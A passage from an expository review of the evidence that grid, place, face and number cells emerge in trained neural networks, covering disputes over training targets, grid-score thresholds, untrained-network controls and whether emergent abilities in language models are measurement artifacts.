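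If the amplitudes are equal, with A = B = 1, the transform at zero frequency is 2π × (−0.0432), or about −0.27. The wide bump is as tall as the narrow one but covers four times the area, so inhibition outweighs excitation. Power is highest at zero frequency, and the only other peak, at a wavelength of about 0.55 m, has about 1% as much. The fastest-growing pattern therefore has zero frequency, which means a unit that is equally active everywhere.

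If the amplitude ratio is 4, with A = 4 and B = 1, excitation and inhibition cancel at zero frequency and

p̃(k) = 2π × 0.0576 × [exp(−0.0072k²) − exp(−0.0288k²)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(0.0216k²) = 4, so k² = 1.386/0.0216 ≈ 64.2 and k ≈ 8.01 per metre. The peak is therefore at a wavelength of 2π/8.01 ≈ 0.78 m. With equal amplitudes, the target has no power at this wavelength. Changing the relative height of the two bumps is enough to change the target's strongest pattern from a flat map to a periodic one.

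A single Gaussian has its peak at zero frequency for any width, which fits the failure of Gaussian targets in the sweep.

The peak fixes the wavelength but not the direction, because waves in all directions with k near 8 have the same power. Requiring non-negative activity helps determine which of these waves combine. Two perpendicular waves of height 1 add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3, which loses less when the unit cannot go negative. Sorscher and colleagues proved that, for waves of equal power, a penalty on negative activity favours such triplets. The spacing of the resulting lattice is 2/√3 times the wavelength, or about 0.91 m here.

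None of these steps involves velocity, memory or movement. The lattice comes from the shape of the target and the limit on negative activity.

### The target in the code

The amplitudes matter to the dispute because Schaeffer and colleagues found a discrepancy between several papers and their code. The 2019 paper, a 2020 preprint of the longer version and a related paper from 2021 described a difference of Gaussians with both amplitudes set to 1, but the code used a difference of softmaxes.

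A softmax divides each cell's bump by the sum of the bumps over all cells. If the cells cover the room evenly, that sum is proportional to the square of the bump's width, at least away from the walls. When the surround is twice as wide as the centre, its sum is four times as large, so the division makes the centre four times as tall as the surround. At that ratio, the power at zero frequency cancels. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target the papers had described, in which the centre and surround have equal amplitudes, and no grids appeared.

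In the methods section of their 2023 version, Sorscher and colleagues state the target correctly, as a difference of softmaxes that resembles a difference of Gaussians "but with a slightly different normalization". They explain that they did this to match the tuning curves of Banino and colleagues, and there is no sign that anyone meant to hide the change. Still, anyone who followed the earlier descriptions would have built a network without grids, and readers of the 2023 version could easily take the normalisation for a technicality.

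Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether the theory also predicts when grids will appear. They varied the amplitudes of a difference of Gaussians within the range where its power peaks at a suitable wavelength. Only one of 1,086 runs produced units as grid-like as those of the difference-of-softmaxes networks. Its amplitude ratio was about 3.57, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly. The test was strict, because a run had to match the best-known target. However, most of the other runs scored no better than smoothed noise, so the peak seems to be necessary for a lattice but far from sufficient.

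### Spacing, modules and realistic place cells

The target also determines the spacing of the lattice. In the formulas above, doubling both widths doubles the preferred wavelength. As the theory predicted, wider place cells in the target produced larger spacing in the trained networks. But because the researcher chose the width, a match between the spacing in a network and the spacing in a rat is no evidence about path integration.

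Almost all networks formed a single module, meaning one cluster of grid spacings, and only changing the target's width produced a different cluster. When Schaeffer and colleagues combined results from networks trained with different target widths, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the brain's 1.4. Several modules matter for navigation because a single lattice repeats, so an animal cannot use it alone to work out which repeat it is in.

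They also replaced the uniform place cells with more realistic ones, since real place cells have fields of different widths and many have several fields. In the new targets, each cell had one field plus a random number of extra fields, averaging three, and the widths ranged from 0.06 to 1 metre. The target was still a difference of softmaxes, and the networks used the architecture and activation function that had worked best. The networks located the animal as accurately as before but developed no grid cells.

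This result weakens the biological interpretation of the original targets. Hippocampal place cells do not have the inhibitory surround that the theory requires, and their firing fields cluster near walls, landmarks and rewarded places instead of covering a room evenly. A target built from them would lack both the shape and the uniformity needed to select a single wavelength.

### The case for the theory

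Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the sweep confirmed their theory, because hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and do not appear where the theory rules them out. The failures with single Gaussians and with equal amplitudes do largely follow from the Fourier argument. The theory can therefore be used to predict which of two nearly identical targets will fail, not just to describe one network that happened to succeed.

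Each simulated place cell in the target has a single bump, and nothing in the network's output repeats across the room, so it is also unfair to say that the target simply contains grid cells. The lattice appears only in the hidden units, and explaining why took a mathematical argument. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) found in each of three very different architectures that broad targets without a surround gave square lattices, targets with a surround gave irregular patterns, and a surround together with a non-negativity constraint gave hexagonal lattices.

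Their networks also learned much that the target did not specify. When the velocity input stopped, the networks settled into one of many stable activity patterns. These patterns lay roughly on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as does the activity recorded from real grid cells. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the networks kept tracking position well outside the arena in which they had trained. Individual connections looked disordered, but averaged over the population they had the pattern of excitation and inhibition that theorists had built into earlier models by hand.

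The need for particular settings does not refute the theory either. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who criticize the theory on other grounds, point out in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that "the brain could simply use these parameters". Evolution has had ample time to produce an unusual setting, and many real biological mechanisms would fail in most randomly chosen models. Sorscher and colleagues add that the training procedure is only a way of searching for good path integrators. They do not present it as a model of how young animals develop grid cells, and any signals with the same spatial correlations as their place cells would also work.

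This defence works well for the claim that path integration, non-negative activity and a target of the right shape are together sufficient to produce grid cells, but it does not help the claim that path integration itself is responsible. If the brain does use these parameters, some population that grid cells help to drive should have centre-surround fields of nearly uniform width. This prediction is testable, and the evidence so far from place cells is against it.

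### The rejoinders

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that they had always objected to researchers choosing a target because it produced lattices and then presenting the lattices as a result of path integration, not to fine-tuning itself. They noted that the difference-of-softmaxes target does not improve path integration, so the task gives no reason to choose it. They also said that the theory describes the Fourier structure of targets, not networks that path-integrate.

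The best evidence for this reading comes from their opponents. Sorscher and colleagues compared three architectures, one of which was a single-layer network that received place cell activity and did no path integration. It developed hexagonal lattices under the same conditions as the other two. The 2019 work had also found lattices in simple networks that only reproduced place cell activity, without any velocity signal. If lattices form without path integration, finding them in networks trained to do it is poor evidence that the task caused them.

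Sorscher and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the mere existence of grid cells does not imply path integration, and in the summary on the first page of their 2023 paper they call centre-surround outputs essential. But Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the paper's abstract and highlights emphasize path integration and omit the surround.

The two groups also disagree about simulations. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported that small changes in the width of the target could remove the grids. They say the defence tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, in networks with 4,096 hidden units, whereas their own tests had covered 8 to 20 centimetres in networks with 1,024. When they repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, they found the same sensitivity to width.

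The two groups also disagreed about single-Gaussian targets, which would be easier to justify biologically. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complicated architecture and 50% dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training. When they reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared while path integration remained accurate. They also tried Gaussians of various widths in the simpler networks of the earlier papers, and none produced lattices. The disagreement is therefore partly about which other choices a researcher can make and still attribute the result to the target.

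They also found a result that the theory does not explain. Under the theory, replacing tanh with ReLU should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. In their networks, the change made units more hexagonal but raised square-symmetry scores even more, and the same networks contained both hexagonal and square units.

Such mismatches probably arise because the theory makes simplifying assumptions that do not hold in real training. It treats a unit's activity as a fixed function of position from the start, but a recurrent network has to learn to keep track of position before its units can have stable maps. It also assumes that the maps of different units do not overlap, whereas many grid cells in trained networks and in brains have nearly the same map. The theory is therefore more useful for ruling out targets than for establishing that a network will develop grids.

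### What path integration contributes

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed about two decades of theories of why the brain has grid cells, and their conclusion favours path integration more than the sweep alone does. They argue that grid cells follow from requiring a code to identify position accurately, support path integration, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates, all together.

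Their main argument concerns modules rather than lattices. Suppose all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. If one cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This rule is the same at every point of the lattice, so the network has to learn it only once. Place cells with a single field allow the same rule, but each cell can represent only one location. Cells with several irregular fields can identify more locations, but the network has to learn separately what follows each combination of active cells.

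A shared lattice is a disadvantage for a code that only has to identify position, because if one cell in the module can't distinguish two locations, the others can't either. Rotating some of the lattices would help distinguish the locations, and roughly this happens in models without path integration. When trained on difference-of-Gaussians targets, these models produce two groups of hexagonal lattices, rotated 30 degrees relative to each other. Experimenters do not observe this arrangement in animals. Models that must also path-integrate produce lattices with a common orientation.

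Dorrell and Whittington also calculated optimal codes directly, changing one requirement at a time. The results below are for codes with few neurons relative to the number of positions.

| Objective for encoding position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

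This is much better evidence that path integration plays a causal role than the original networks provided, because the grid cells disappear when the path-integration requirement is removed. But it supports a different claim, that path integration explains why the cells of a module share a lattice. The hexagonal lattice alone can arise without path integration. The grid cells also depend on the number of neurons. When there were more neurons than positions, place cells were optimal in all four cases.

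The review's account of the biology is open to challenge. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which a genetic change in mice impaired path integration and disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. Referees for eLife objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the review overstated the evidence. In their published response, Dorrell and Whittington agreed and promised to soften the claim. One referee added that real grid-cell modules are less uniform than the theory assumes, with small but consistent differences in orientation and spacing. Dorrell and Whittington replied that recurrent networks trained by Sorscher and colleagues show similar variation, which suggests that such variation is compatible with path integration.

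A referee also objected that the neural network studies combined two aims, supporting a hypothesis about what grid cells are for and finding the parameters that yield them. A researcher who is free to adjust the parameters until grids appear learns little about the hypothesis, since another task might have yielded grids with other parameters. Dorrell and Whittington disagreed, answering that a theory consists of its task and its parameters together, and that a theory with very specific parameter values can still be useful. That is reasonable for judging whether a complete model fits the data. But the claim that grid cells emerge from path integration attributes them to the task, and the fit of the complete model does not show which part of it produced them.

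### Which units do the integrating

How the trained networks solve the task is also a puzzle. Dorrell and Whittington report that two groups, Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues, found units in standard recurrent networks with band-like maps, active along parallel stripes across the arena. These units appeared to perform the path integration, and the networks could path-integrate without their grid cells.

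Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, offer an explanation that the review endorses. The network splits two-dimensional movement into movement along separate directions. For each direction, a ring of units tracks how far the animal has gone, and a unit that follows only one direction has a striped map. Grid cells arise from combinations of these stripes because the training loss rewards them.

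If this is right, the network has grid cells mainly because the target calls for them, and path integration happens elsewhere. But when Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores from their own network, path integration became considerably worse, while removing those with the lowest scores had little effect. Both findings could be correct, since the groups trained their networks differently, but then the role of grid cells varies between networks that have them. A researcher cannot tell from a lattice in a unit's map whether the network relies on that unit for path integration.

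The brain seems to use yet another mechanism. Some cells in the entorhinal cortex respond to a combination of grid position and heading, and their connections suggest that they shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. No trained network in the review developed this mechanism.

### Why several modules need a nonlinear objective

The other puzzle is why the networks form only a single module. Dorrell and Whittington trace this to the objective that most studies used for encoding position. N neurons can identify N locations if each location has its own neuron, but in principle they can identify up to 2ᴺ (1,024 for ten neurons) if each location has its own combination of active neurons. Several modules together encode location through such combinations, but a linear decoder, which adds up the activity of neurons with fixed weights, cannot in general pick out one particular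 combination.

Many common objectives have a similar limitation. They go on rewarding a network for separating two locations that its activity already distinguishes well, and so give it little reason to work on the ones it still confuses. Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, therefore used a penalty that contains the term

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the activity patterns for two locations. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers the term from 1 to 0.61. Increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The code gains almost nothing by separating distinct locations further, and does best by resolving the pairs it still confuses. Combined with path integration and limits on activity, this objective yields several modules.

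Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules are the optimal solution, and both use this objective. Other models that report several modules divide the units into modules beforehand. An eLife referee suggested that if path integration and an efficient code give only one module, the brain may have several for some other reason, and adding terms to the objective until more modules appear could hide that. Dorrell and Whittington consider their explanation the simplest available but agree that it could be wrong.

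### Whether the newer losses build in the answer

Several newer models drop the centre-surround target. Many of them use a conformal loss, which requires distances between activity patterns to match distances in space for nearby locations:

exp(−d²/2σ²) × (d − D)²,

where d is now the distance between two locations and D the distance between their activity patterns. It seems natural to ask this of a map, and the formula mentions neither lattices nor place cells.

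But Dorrell and Whittington show that this loss also selects a wavelength. The exponential factor gives weight only to pairs of locations within about σ of each other. A wave much longer than σ barely changes over that distance, so it barely separates nearby locations. A very short wave makes nearby locations as different as distant ones. The loss therefore favours intermediate wavelengths, and σ sets the grid spacing, much as place cell width does in the older models. The choice of penalty also matters, because penalising the sum of firing rates gives hexagonal lattices and penalising their squares does not, though nobody has explained why.

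Other models put periodicity in through their definition of path integration. Dorrell and colleagues require that the same matrix W(Δx) updates the code for a movement Δx from every starting point:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x).

A code with this property provably consists of a small number of waves. The requirement is reasonable because a rule that works everywhere is easy to learn and reuse, but it is stricter than path integration needs. Thousands of networks in the 2022 sweep tracked position without lattices, so other solutions exist. The model supports only the claim that grid cells suit path integration that uses one reusable linear rule per movement.

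The critics' own alternative raises the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues' *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023) uses no place cell targets, and its networks develop several modules. It combines the matrix update with ReLU units, activity of fixed total size, a conformal loss, a loss that separates locations and another that limits the network's capacity. The network has to find the lattices without a target that describes them. The researchers had reasons from coding theory for these ingredients, but they also chose them knowing what they hoped to find.

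These models improve on the difference-of-softmaxes target because their ingredients have a stated purpose in encoding position, and researchers have removed some of them one at a time to see what each contributes. Dorrell and Whittington also see robustness in the fact that many different versions of the three requirements lead to grid cells. That argument would be stronger if the versions were independent, but researchers designed most of them after 2005, when the lattice was already known. Plausible objectives that led to place cells instead were also unlikely to become popular as theories of grid cells.

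### Predictions from attractor models

Evidence can still support a model whose designer built in the lattice if the model correctly predicts something else. Continuous attractor models, an older approach to grid cells, are an example. They typically consist of a sheet of simulated neurons, each of which excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further away. Activity on the sheet forms regularly spaced bumps, for the same mathematical reason that a centre-surround target selects a wavelength. Velocity signals move the bumps across the sheet, and each neuron fires when a bump passes over it, so the places in the room where it fires form a lattice-like pattern.

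Theorists choose the connections in these models to produce the lattice, so its appearance is not unexpected. But if fixed connections hold the pattern together, two grid cells that fire together in one room should also fire together in another room, however different, and during sleep. The possible activity patterns of a module should also form a torus. Experimenters later confirmed these predictions and found a grid-like arrangement of cells in the cortex. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that trained networks should have to meet the same standard.

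Trained networks have so far only partly met the standard of predicting something new. Sorscher and colleagues' networks reproduce the toroidal structure of grid-cell activity, but researchers already expected it from the attractor models. Dorrell and colleagues' objective implies that the lattices of successive grid modules should be rotated by small angles relative to one another. This agrees with measurements, although experimenters had published some of them before the model existed.

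Attractor models came closest to predicting grid cells. In 1997, eight years before grid cells were discovered, Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that a finite set of neurons could represent unlimited space by repeating its activity periodically. Their model implied cells that fire on a square lattice rather than the hexagonal one later observed.

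## Scoring single units and setting thresholds

Researchers usually decide whether to call a unit a grid cell, or another type of cell, in three steps: they record its activity under different conditions, compute a score from that activity, and count the unit if the score exceeds a threshold. For face cells, the conditions are pictures, and the score may be a statistical comparison between responses to faces and responses to other objects. For number cells, the conditions are pictures with different numbers of dots, and for place cells and grid cells they are positions in an arena. There are several defensible ways to carry out each step, and units in untrained networks can pass some of the resulting tests.

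### How the grid score works

The grid score measures how well a unit's map matches itself after certain rotations. Most of the studies in the grid-cell dispute compute it roughly like this:

1. Divide the arena into small squares and average the unit's activity in each. This gives a rate map.
2. Shift a copy of the map by every possible distance and direction, and correlate the overlapping parts. Plotting the correlation for each shift gives the autocorrelogram. A triangular lattice produces a central peak with six others around it, because there are six shortest shifts that carry the lattice onto itself.
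3. Cut out a ring that contains the six outer peaks but not the central one, which every map has.
4. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated copy with the original. Call these correlations ρ₃₀, ρ₆₀ and so on.
5. Compute the score:

min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀).

A hexagonal map gets a high grid score because its six evenly spaced peaks line up with one another after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees and fall in the gaps after a rotation of 30, 90 or 150 degrees. A square lattice scores below zero because it matches itself at 90 degrees.

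The formula does not include a threshold, so researchers have to choose one. Schaeffer and colleagues used 0.8 in their 2022 sweep, while others have used 0.3 or 0.1.

### Why smooth noise can score well

Only three of the five correlations are distinct. Shifting a map ten centimetres north produces the same overlap as shifting it ten centimetres south, so every autocorrelogram looks the same after a 180-degree turn. A turn of 120 degrees is therefore equivalent to a turn of 60 degrees the other way, and ρ₁₂₀ equals ρ₆₀ apart from small pixelation errors. For the same reason, ρ₁₅₀ equals ρ₃₀. The score reduces to ρ₆₀ − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀).

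The half-turn symmetry also restricts the patterns that can appear around the ring. They can contain only waves with an even number of peaks. Suppose that waves with two, four and six peaks account for shares p₂, p₄ and p₆ of the variation, and that there is nothing else. Then

ρ₆₀ = p₆ − (p₂ + p₄)/2

ρ₃₀ = (p₂ − p₄)/2 − p₆

ρ₉₀ = p₄ − p₂ − p₆.

A perfect six-peaked pattern has p₆ = 1 and scores 1 − (−1) = 2. If the three waves have equal shares, ρ₆₀ is 0 and the other two correlations are both −0.33, so the score is 0.33. The six-peaked wave in this ring is no stronger than the two- or four-peaked wave, yet the ring passes a threshold of 0.3. If the six-peaked wave has a 40% share and the other two have 30% each, the score is 0.5. Real rings also vary with distance from the centre, which adds equally to all the correlations and shrinks the difference between them. Still, a pattern can have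 a positive score, even a fairly large one, without being a lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues scored random maps that had no lattice. They generated these maps, each 40 by 40 pixels, from waves with at most 0.0625 cycles per pixel, or 2.5 cycles across the map. Such low-pass filtered noise has only a few broad bumps, which can easily form a rough triangle. They used these maps to criticize Banino and colleagues' network, whose units scored no higher than the noise. Dorrell and Whittington repeat the concern in their review.

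This comparison undermines the claim that the units were hexagonal, because the score meant to support it would have been just as high without any lattice. It does not show that the units were noise, since the network could track position inside its training arena and its activity therefore carried spatial information. The scores in Sorscher and colleagues' own ReLU networks were clearly higher.

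The noise has to resemble the units in other respects for the comparison to be fair. Very rough noise would score low, so any smooth map would look unusual beside it. Schaeffer and colleagues also cut off the low values of their filtered noise, since ReLU units cannot be negative. Even then, a high score is only a first screening. Some units in their networks with Gaussian targets scored high because their maps had triangular symmetry, but the pattern did not repeat. They therefore treat the number of units above the threshold as an upper bound on the number of grid cells.

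Some researchers use the name "grid cell" even more loosely. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, assigned each picture in two image collections a position on a plane and trained networks to output that position as the activity of 256 simulated place cells. Hidden units responded in separate spots on the plane. The researchers acknowledge that the spots did not form typical hexagonal grids, but count them as support for grid cells as a universal representation. In their navigation networks, hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each update. With a higher learning rate, the patterns became four-sided.

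### Selecting from thousands of units

Even if only 1% of maps without a lattice exceed the threshold, a network with 4,096 units would contain about 41 "grid cells" by chance, so finding one or even ten would not be evidence that grid cells had emerged. To keep the chance of any false positive below about 5%, the false-positive rate per unit would have to be no more than 0.05/4,096, or roughly 1 in 80,000.

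Figures can make this worse because they often show only the best maps. The 25 highest-scoring units out of 4,096 are the top 0.6%, and the top 0.6% of filtered noise maps would also look much more regular than typical noise. Sorscher and colleagues show the 25 most grid-like maps from each network and brain recording they compare, but they also report the distribution of scores, which avoids the problem.

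The count of units above the threshold is more informative if the researcher knows how many would pass by chance. If 400 units pass when only 41 would be expected to by chance, the network probably has some structure that the noise lacks. However, units in the same network share inputs and weights, so chance passes come in groups, and their number varies more from run to run than it would if the units were independent.

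### A current case: 58 grid cells or 542

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, address a criticism of earlier models by dropping the simulated place cells from the training target. Their network has 2,048 recurrent units, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and half of them receive no direct input. It learns to predict the next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked observation and the animal's movement. Nearby places produce similar observations, but the network never receives the animal's coordinates.

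To count as a grid cell, a unit had to be active, carry enough spatial information, and have at least four firing fields, a positive ρ₆₀ and a grid score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the number of grid-like units in the network from 58 (2.8% of all units) to 542 (26%).

Wang and colleagues suggest that the lower threshold picks up units with real but distorted lattices, for example near the walls. This is plausible, because a map that is triangular in the middle but bent at the edges would lose much of its score. But smooth noise also passes a threshold of 0.1 more easily than one of 0.3. To tell how many of the additional 484 units have distorted lattices, a researcher would have to apply the full set of criteria to noise maps of the same smoothness.

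Other evidence makes it unlikely that the 58 units passed by accident. When Wang and colleagues averaged the units' autocorrelograms, six peaks remained around the centre. Selecting units by grid score does not favour any particular orientation, so triangular patterns that arose by chance should have different orientations and blur into a ring when averaged. The peaks indicate that many of the units share an orientation, as the cells of a biological module do.

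The count also depends strongly on the seed. Ten runs with the threshold of 0.3 gave 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units (mean and standard deviation), compared with 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units. The network with 58 therefore had more grid cells than most. In one of the experiments that removed a single ingredient, Wang and colleagues allowed units to be both excitatory and inhibitory, and the number of grid cells fell from 58 to 3. They conclude that restricting each unit to one type supports the lattices. But 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the average of the unchanged model. The irregular, stripe-like maps of the remaining units support their conclusion better than the count does.

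In their largest robustness test, they trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, masking and memory decay, each with its own seed, and used the threshold of 0.1. Place cells appeared in almost all configurations, but grid-like patterns appeared mainly at high noise levels and did not form when much of the input was masked. According to the abstract, however, both codes coexist across the 1,000 configurations. The sweep covered noise levels from 0 to 0.45, whereas the model's default is 0.8. It therefore shows how periodic patterns in general depend on these settings, but provides less evidence about how often the stricter kind of grid cell appears.

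### Number cells in untrained networks

Filtered noise shows what scores can occur without any network. An untrained network adds the architecture and the real inputs, so comparing it with the trained network can show whether the selectivity was learned.

Kim, Jang and colleagues reported number-selective units in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). They had outlined the approach in a conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020). For the abstract, they randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, then showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots and found units tuned to particular numbers. Shuffling destroys the patterns that training produced but keeps the same weight values, so this network was not completely untrained.

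The group was interested in biology. Newborn animals of various species can estimate numbers, and monkeys not trained on number tasks have number-selective neurons. KAIST, the group's university, describes the result as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the statistics of feedforward connections, without learning. On this reading, the result in the untrained network is the discovery, because it suggests how a brain could start life with a rough sense of number.

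However, a count of number-selective units hides some differences between trained and untrained networks. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) also found many number-selective units before training, including some that preferred an empty display. But these units' preferred numbers clustered at the extremes, and their responses varied more than in the trained network. A unit whose activity simply rises with the number of dots will "prefer" the largest number tested, and one whose activity falls will prefer the smallest. Units tuned to intermediate numbers were more common after training, as they are in real brains.

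### Face cells and the choice of threshold

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues from the same KAIST group used freshly drawn random weights, which avoids the concern about shuffling. They examined the 43,264 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to other images with p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of units. On average, 250 units met this threshold, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks.

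At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 43 units should pass by chance, and nearly six times that many did. The true false-positive rate may be even lower, since only 0.008% of units in the first layer passed. However, the standard deviation of 63 is about four times what it would be if units were independent, which confirms that selective units come in groups.

Exceeding chance in this sense means only that random units respond differently to the two sets of images. The difference could come from brightness or texture rather than from faces as such. To control for this, Baek and colleagues matched the categories for luminance, contrast, size and position, and showed the units scrambled faces and faces reduced to their texture. The units responded much less to both. They also responded more to several new sets of faces than to other images, and similar numbers of face units appeared when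 the spread of the random weights varied from 5% to 200% of its usual value.

Baek and colleagues conclude that random feedforward connections may be enough to produce a primitive selectivity for faces, which experience could then refine. They also found units selective for other objects, so their account doesn't make faces special. The paper presents the units' selectivity as comparable to that in recordings from monkeys. One test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.077), but another, which is sensitive to the whole shape of the distribution, found one (p = 0.00025).

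Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, reach the opposite conclusion about training. They required a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to every other category with t > 7 (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²), where t is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. They then checked the selected units on a separate set of images. All 36 trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, whereas none of the 20 untrained networks met the criterion. At t > 3, some units in untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not replicate consistently on the new images.

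Part of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Baek and colleagues' p < 0.001 is stricter than t > 3 but far more lenient than t > 7, so a weak preference that exists before training would pass at p < 0.001 but fail at t > 7. The more serious disagreement is about whether the preferences generalise. Baek and colleagues tested units on new faces, while Dipani and Ratan Murty used new images of faces, bodies, scenes and objects, which makes it harder for a unit to pass because of some peculiarity of the original comparison images.

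Together, the two results support the claim that training greatly strengthens category selectivity and makes it more reliable. Whether untrained networks "have face cells" depends on how much selectivity the term requires. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the usual definition includes both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces.

### Spatial cells without navigation

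In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested whether spatial cells require a spatial task. They placed a simulated agent in a virtual room, at 289 locations with 24 viewing directions each, and fed what it saw into image-recognition networks that had never learned to navigate. By standard neuroscience criteria, many of the networks' units were place cells, head-direction cells (which respond when the animal faces a certain way) or border cells (which respond near walls). Networks with random weights also contained such units.

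They conclude that these cell types are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system, and that neuroscientists should stop treating them as the basis of spatial cognition. When they removed the most strongly tuned units, a linear decoder could still recover the agent's position from the rest almost as accurately.

The selectivity may come from the room and the camera as much as from the network's complexity. What an agent sees changes smoothly as it moves and turns, so the images already contain its location and heading. A unit that responds to a poster on one wall will be most active where the poster looks largest, and may therefore be classified as a place cell. The journal eLife has published the paper with public reviews but without a revision by its authors.

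Either way, finding place, head-direction or border cells in a network trained to navigate is weak evidence that navigation produced them. This result may not extend to grid cells, which Luo, Mok and Love did not classify. A regular lattice of activity is much harder to get from smoothly changing images than a single compact patch.

If random networks show selectivity that generalises to new stimuli, then their architecture and inputs are enough to produce it. This is an interesting result about brains and networks, but it counts against a claim that training on a task was responsible, unless training measurably changes the selectivity. Randomised language models raise a similar problem for sparse autoencoders.

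### How a threshold makes gradual change look sudden

Thresholds affect when a representation seems to appear, as well as how many units seem to have it. Suppose the grid scores of 4,096 units follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 6 units exceed a threshold of 0.3. If further training raises every score by 0.1, about 93 do. A researcher who plots only the count will see grid cells seem to emerge suddenly, although each unit's score rose by only 0.1.

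Wang and colleagues report that place cells emerge before grid cells during training, as they do in young rodents. They date each type's emergence to the step when its count first exceeds 5. Their ten runs ended with an average of about 299 place-like units and 30 grid-like units, so five units are 2% of the final number of place cells but 17% of the final number of grid cells. Place cells would therefore reach the threshold first even if both populations grew at the same relative pace. The order may be real, but comparing when each type reached, say, half its final number would be a fairer test.

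The same effect appears in measures of what a network can do. Imagine a problem with ten steps, all of which must be right, and suppose the steps succeed independently with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of correct answers grows more than fivefold. A small test can also make a model seem to lack an ability completely when it has a low success rate. A model that succeeds at a rate of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting all the questions wrong on a 100-question test.

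Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared unpredictably in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of measure could make abilities seem to appear this way. They found that more than 92% of the reported cases on a large collection of tasks came from two measures, one of which required the output to match the right answer exactly. On arithmetic problems, the performance of the GPT-3 models of the time improved much more smoothly when the measure gave partial credit. They also produced apparently sudden abilities in image networks by choosing a suitably strict measure.

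Their argument shows that a strict measure can create a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. The smooth curve for each step in the table above is an assumption, and a network could instead learn a step abruptly. The strict measure is also not wrong, because someone who needs the right sum has little use for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

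Later studies found cases that the choice of measure does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing and only began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. The same pattern appeared with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer.

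Zhao, Qin and colleagues traced some jumps in capability to differences between seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many small networks on artificial tasks and found that runs with identical settings could fall into two groups, those that learned the task and those that did not. The proportion of successful runs changed gradually with network size. A researcher who trained one network at each size might therefore see either steady improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds. Averaging over seeds would give a smoother curve, but the average could show a moderate level of performance that no individual run had.

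A jump can come from a strict measure, an abrupt change in the network, or chance in a single run. To distinguish these, researchers need to use a continuous score and show its full distribution over several seeds at each network size or stage of training.

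## Decoding a world model with probes

Scoring units one at a time misses any variable that a network spreads over many units. To look for such variables, researchers train probes to predict them from a whole layer's activity. Many claims that language models contain a "world model", meaning activity that tracks what the text describes, such as a game board or a map, began with a successful probe. But a probe can succeed for several reasons, and what its score means depends on how the researcher built the probe and what they compared the score with.

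### Training and scoring a probe

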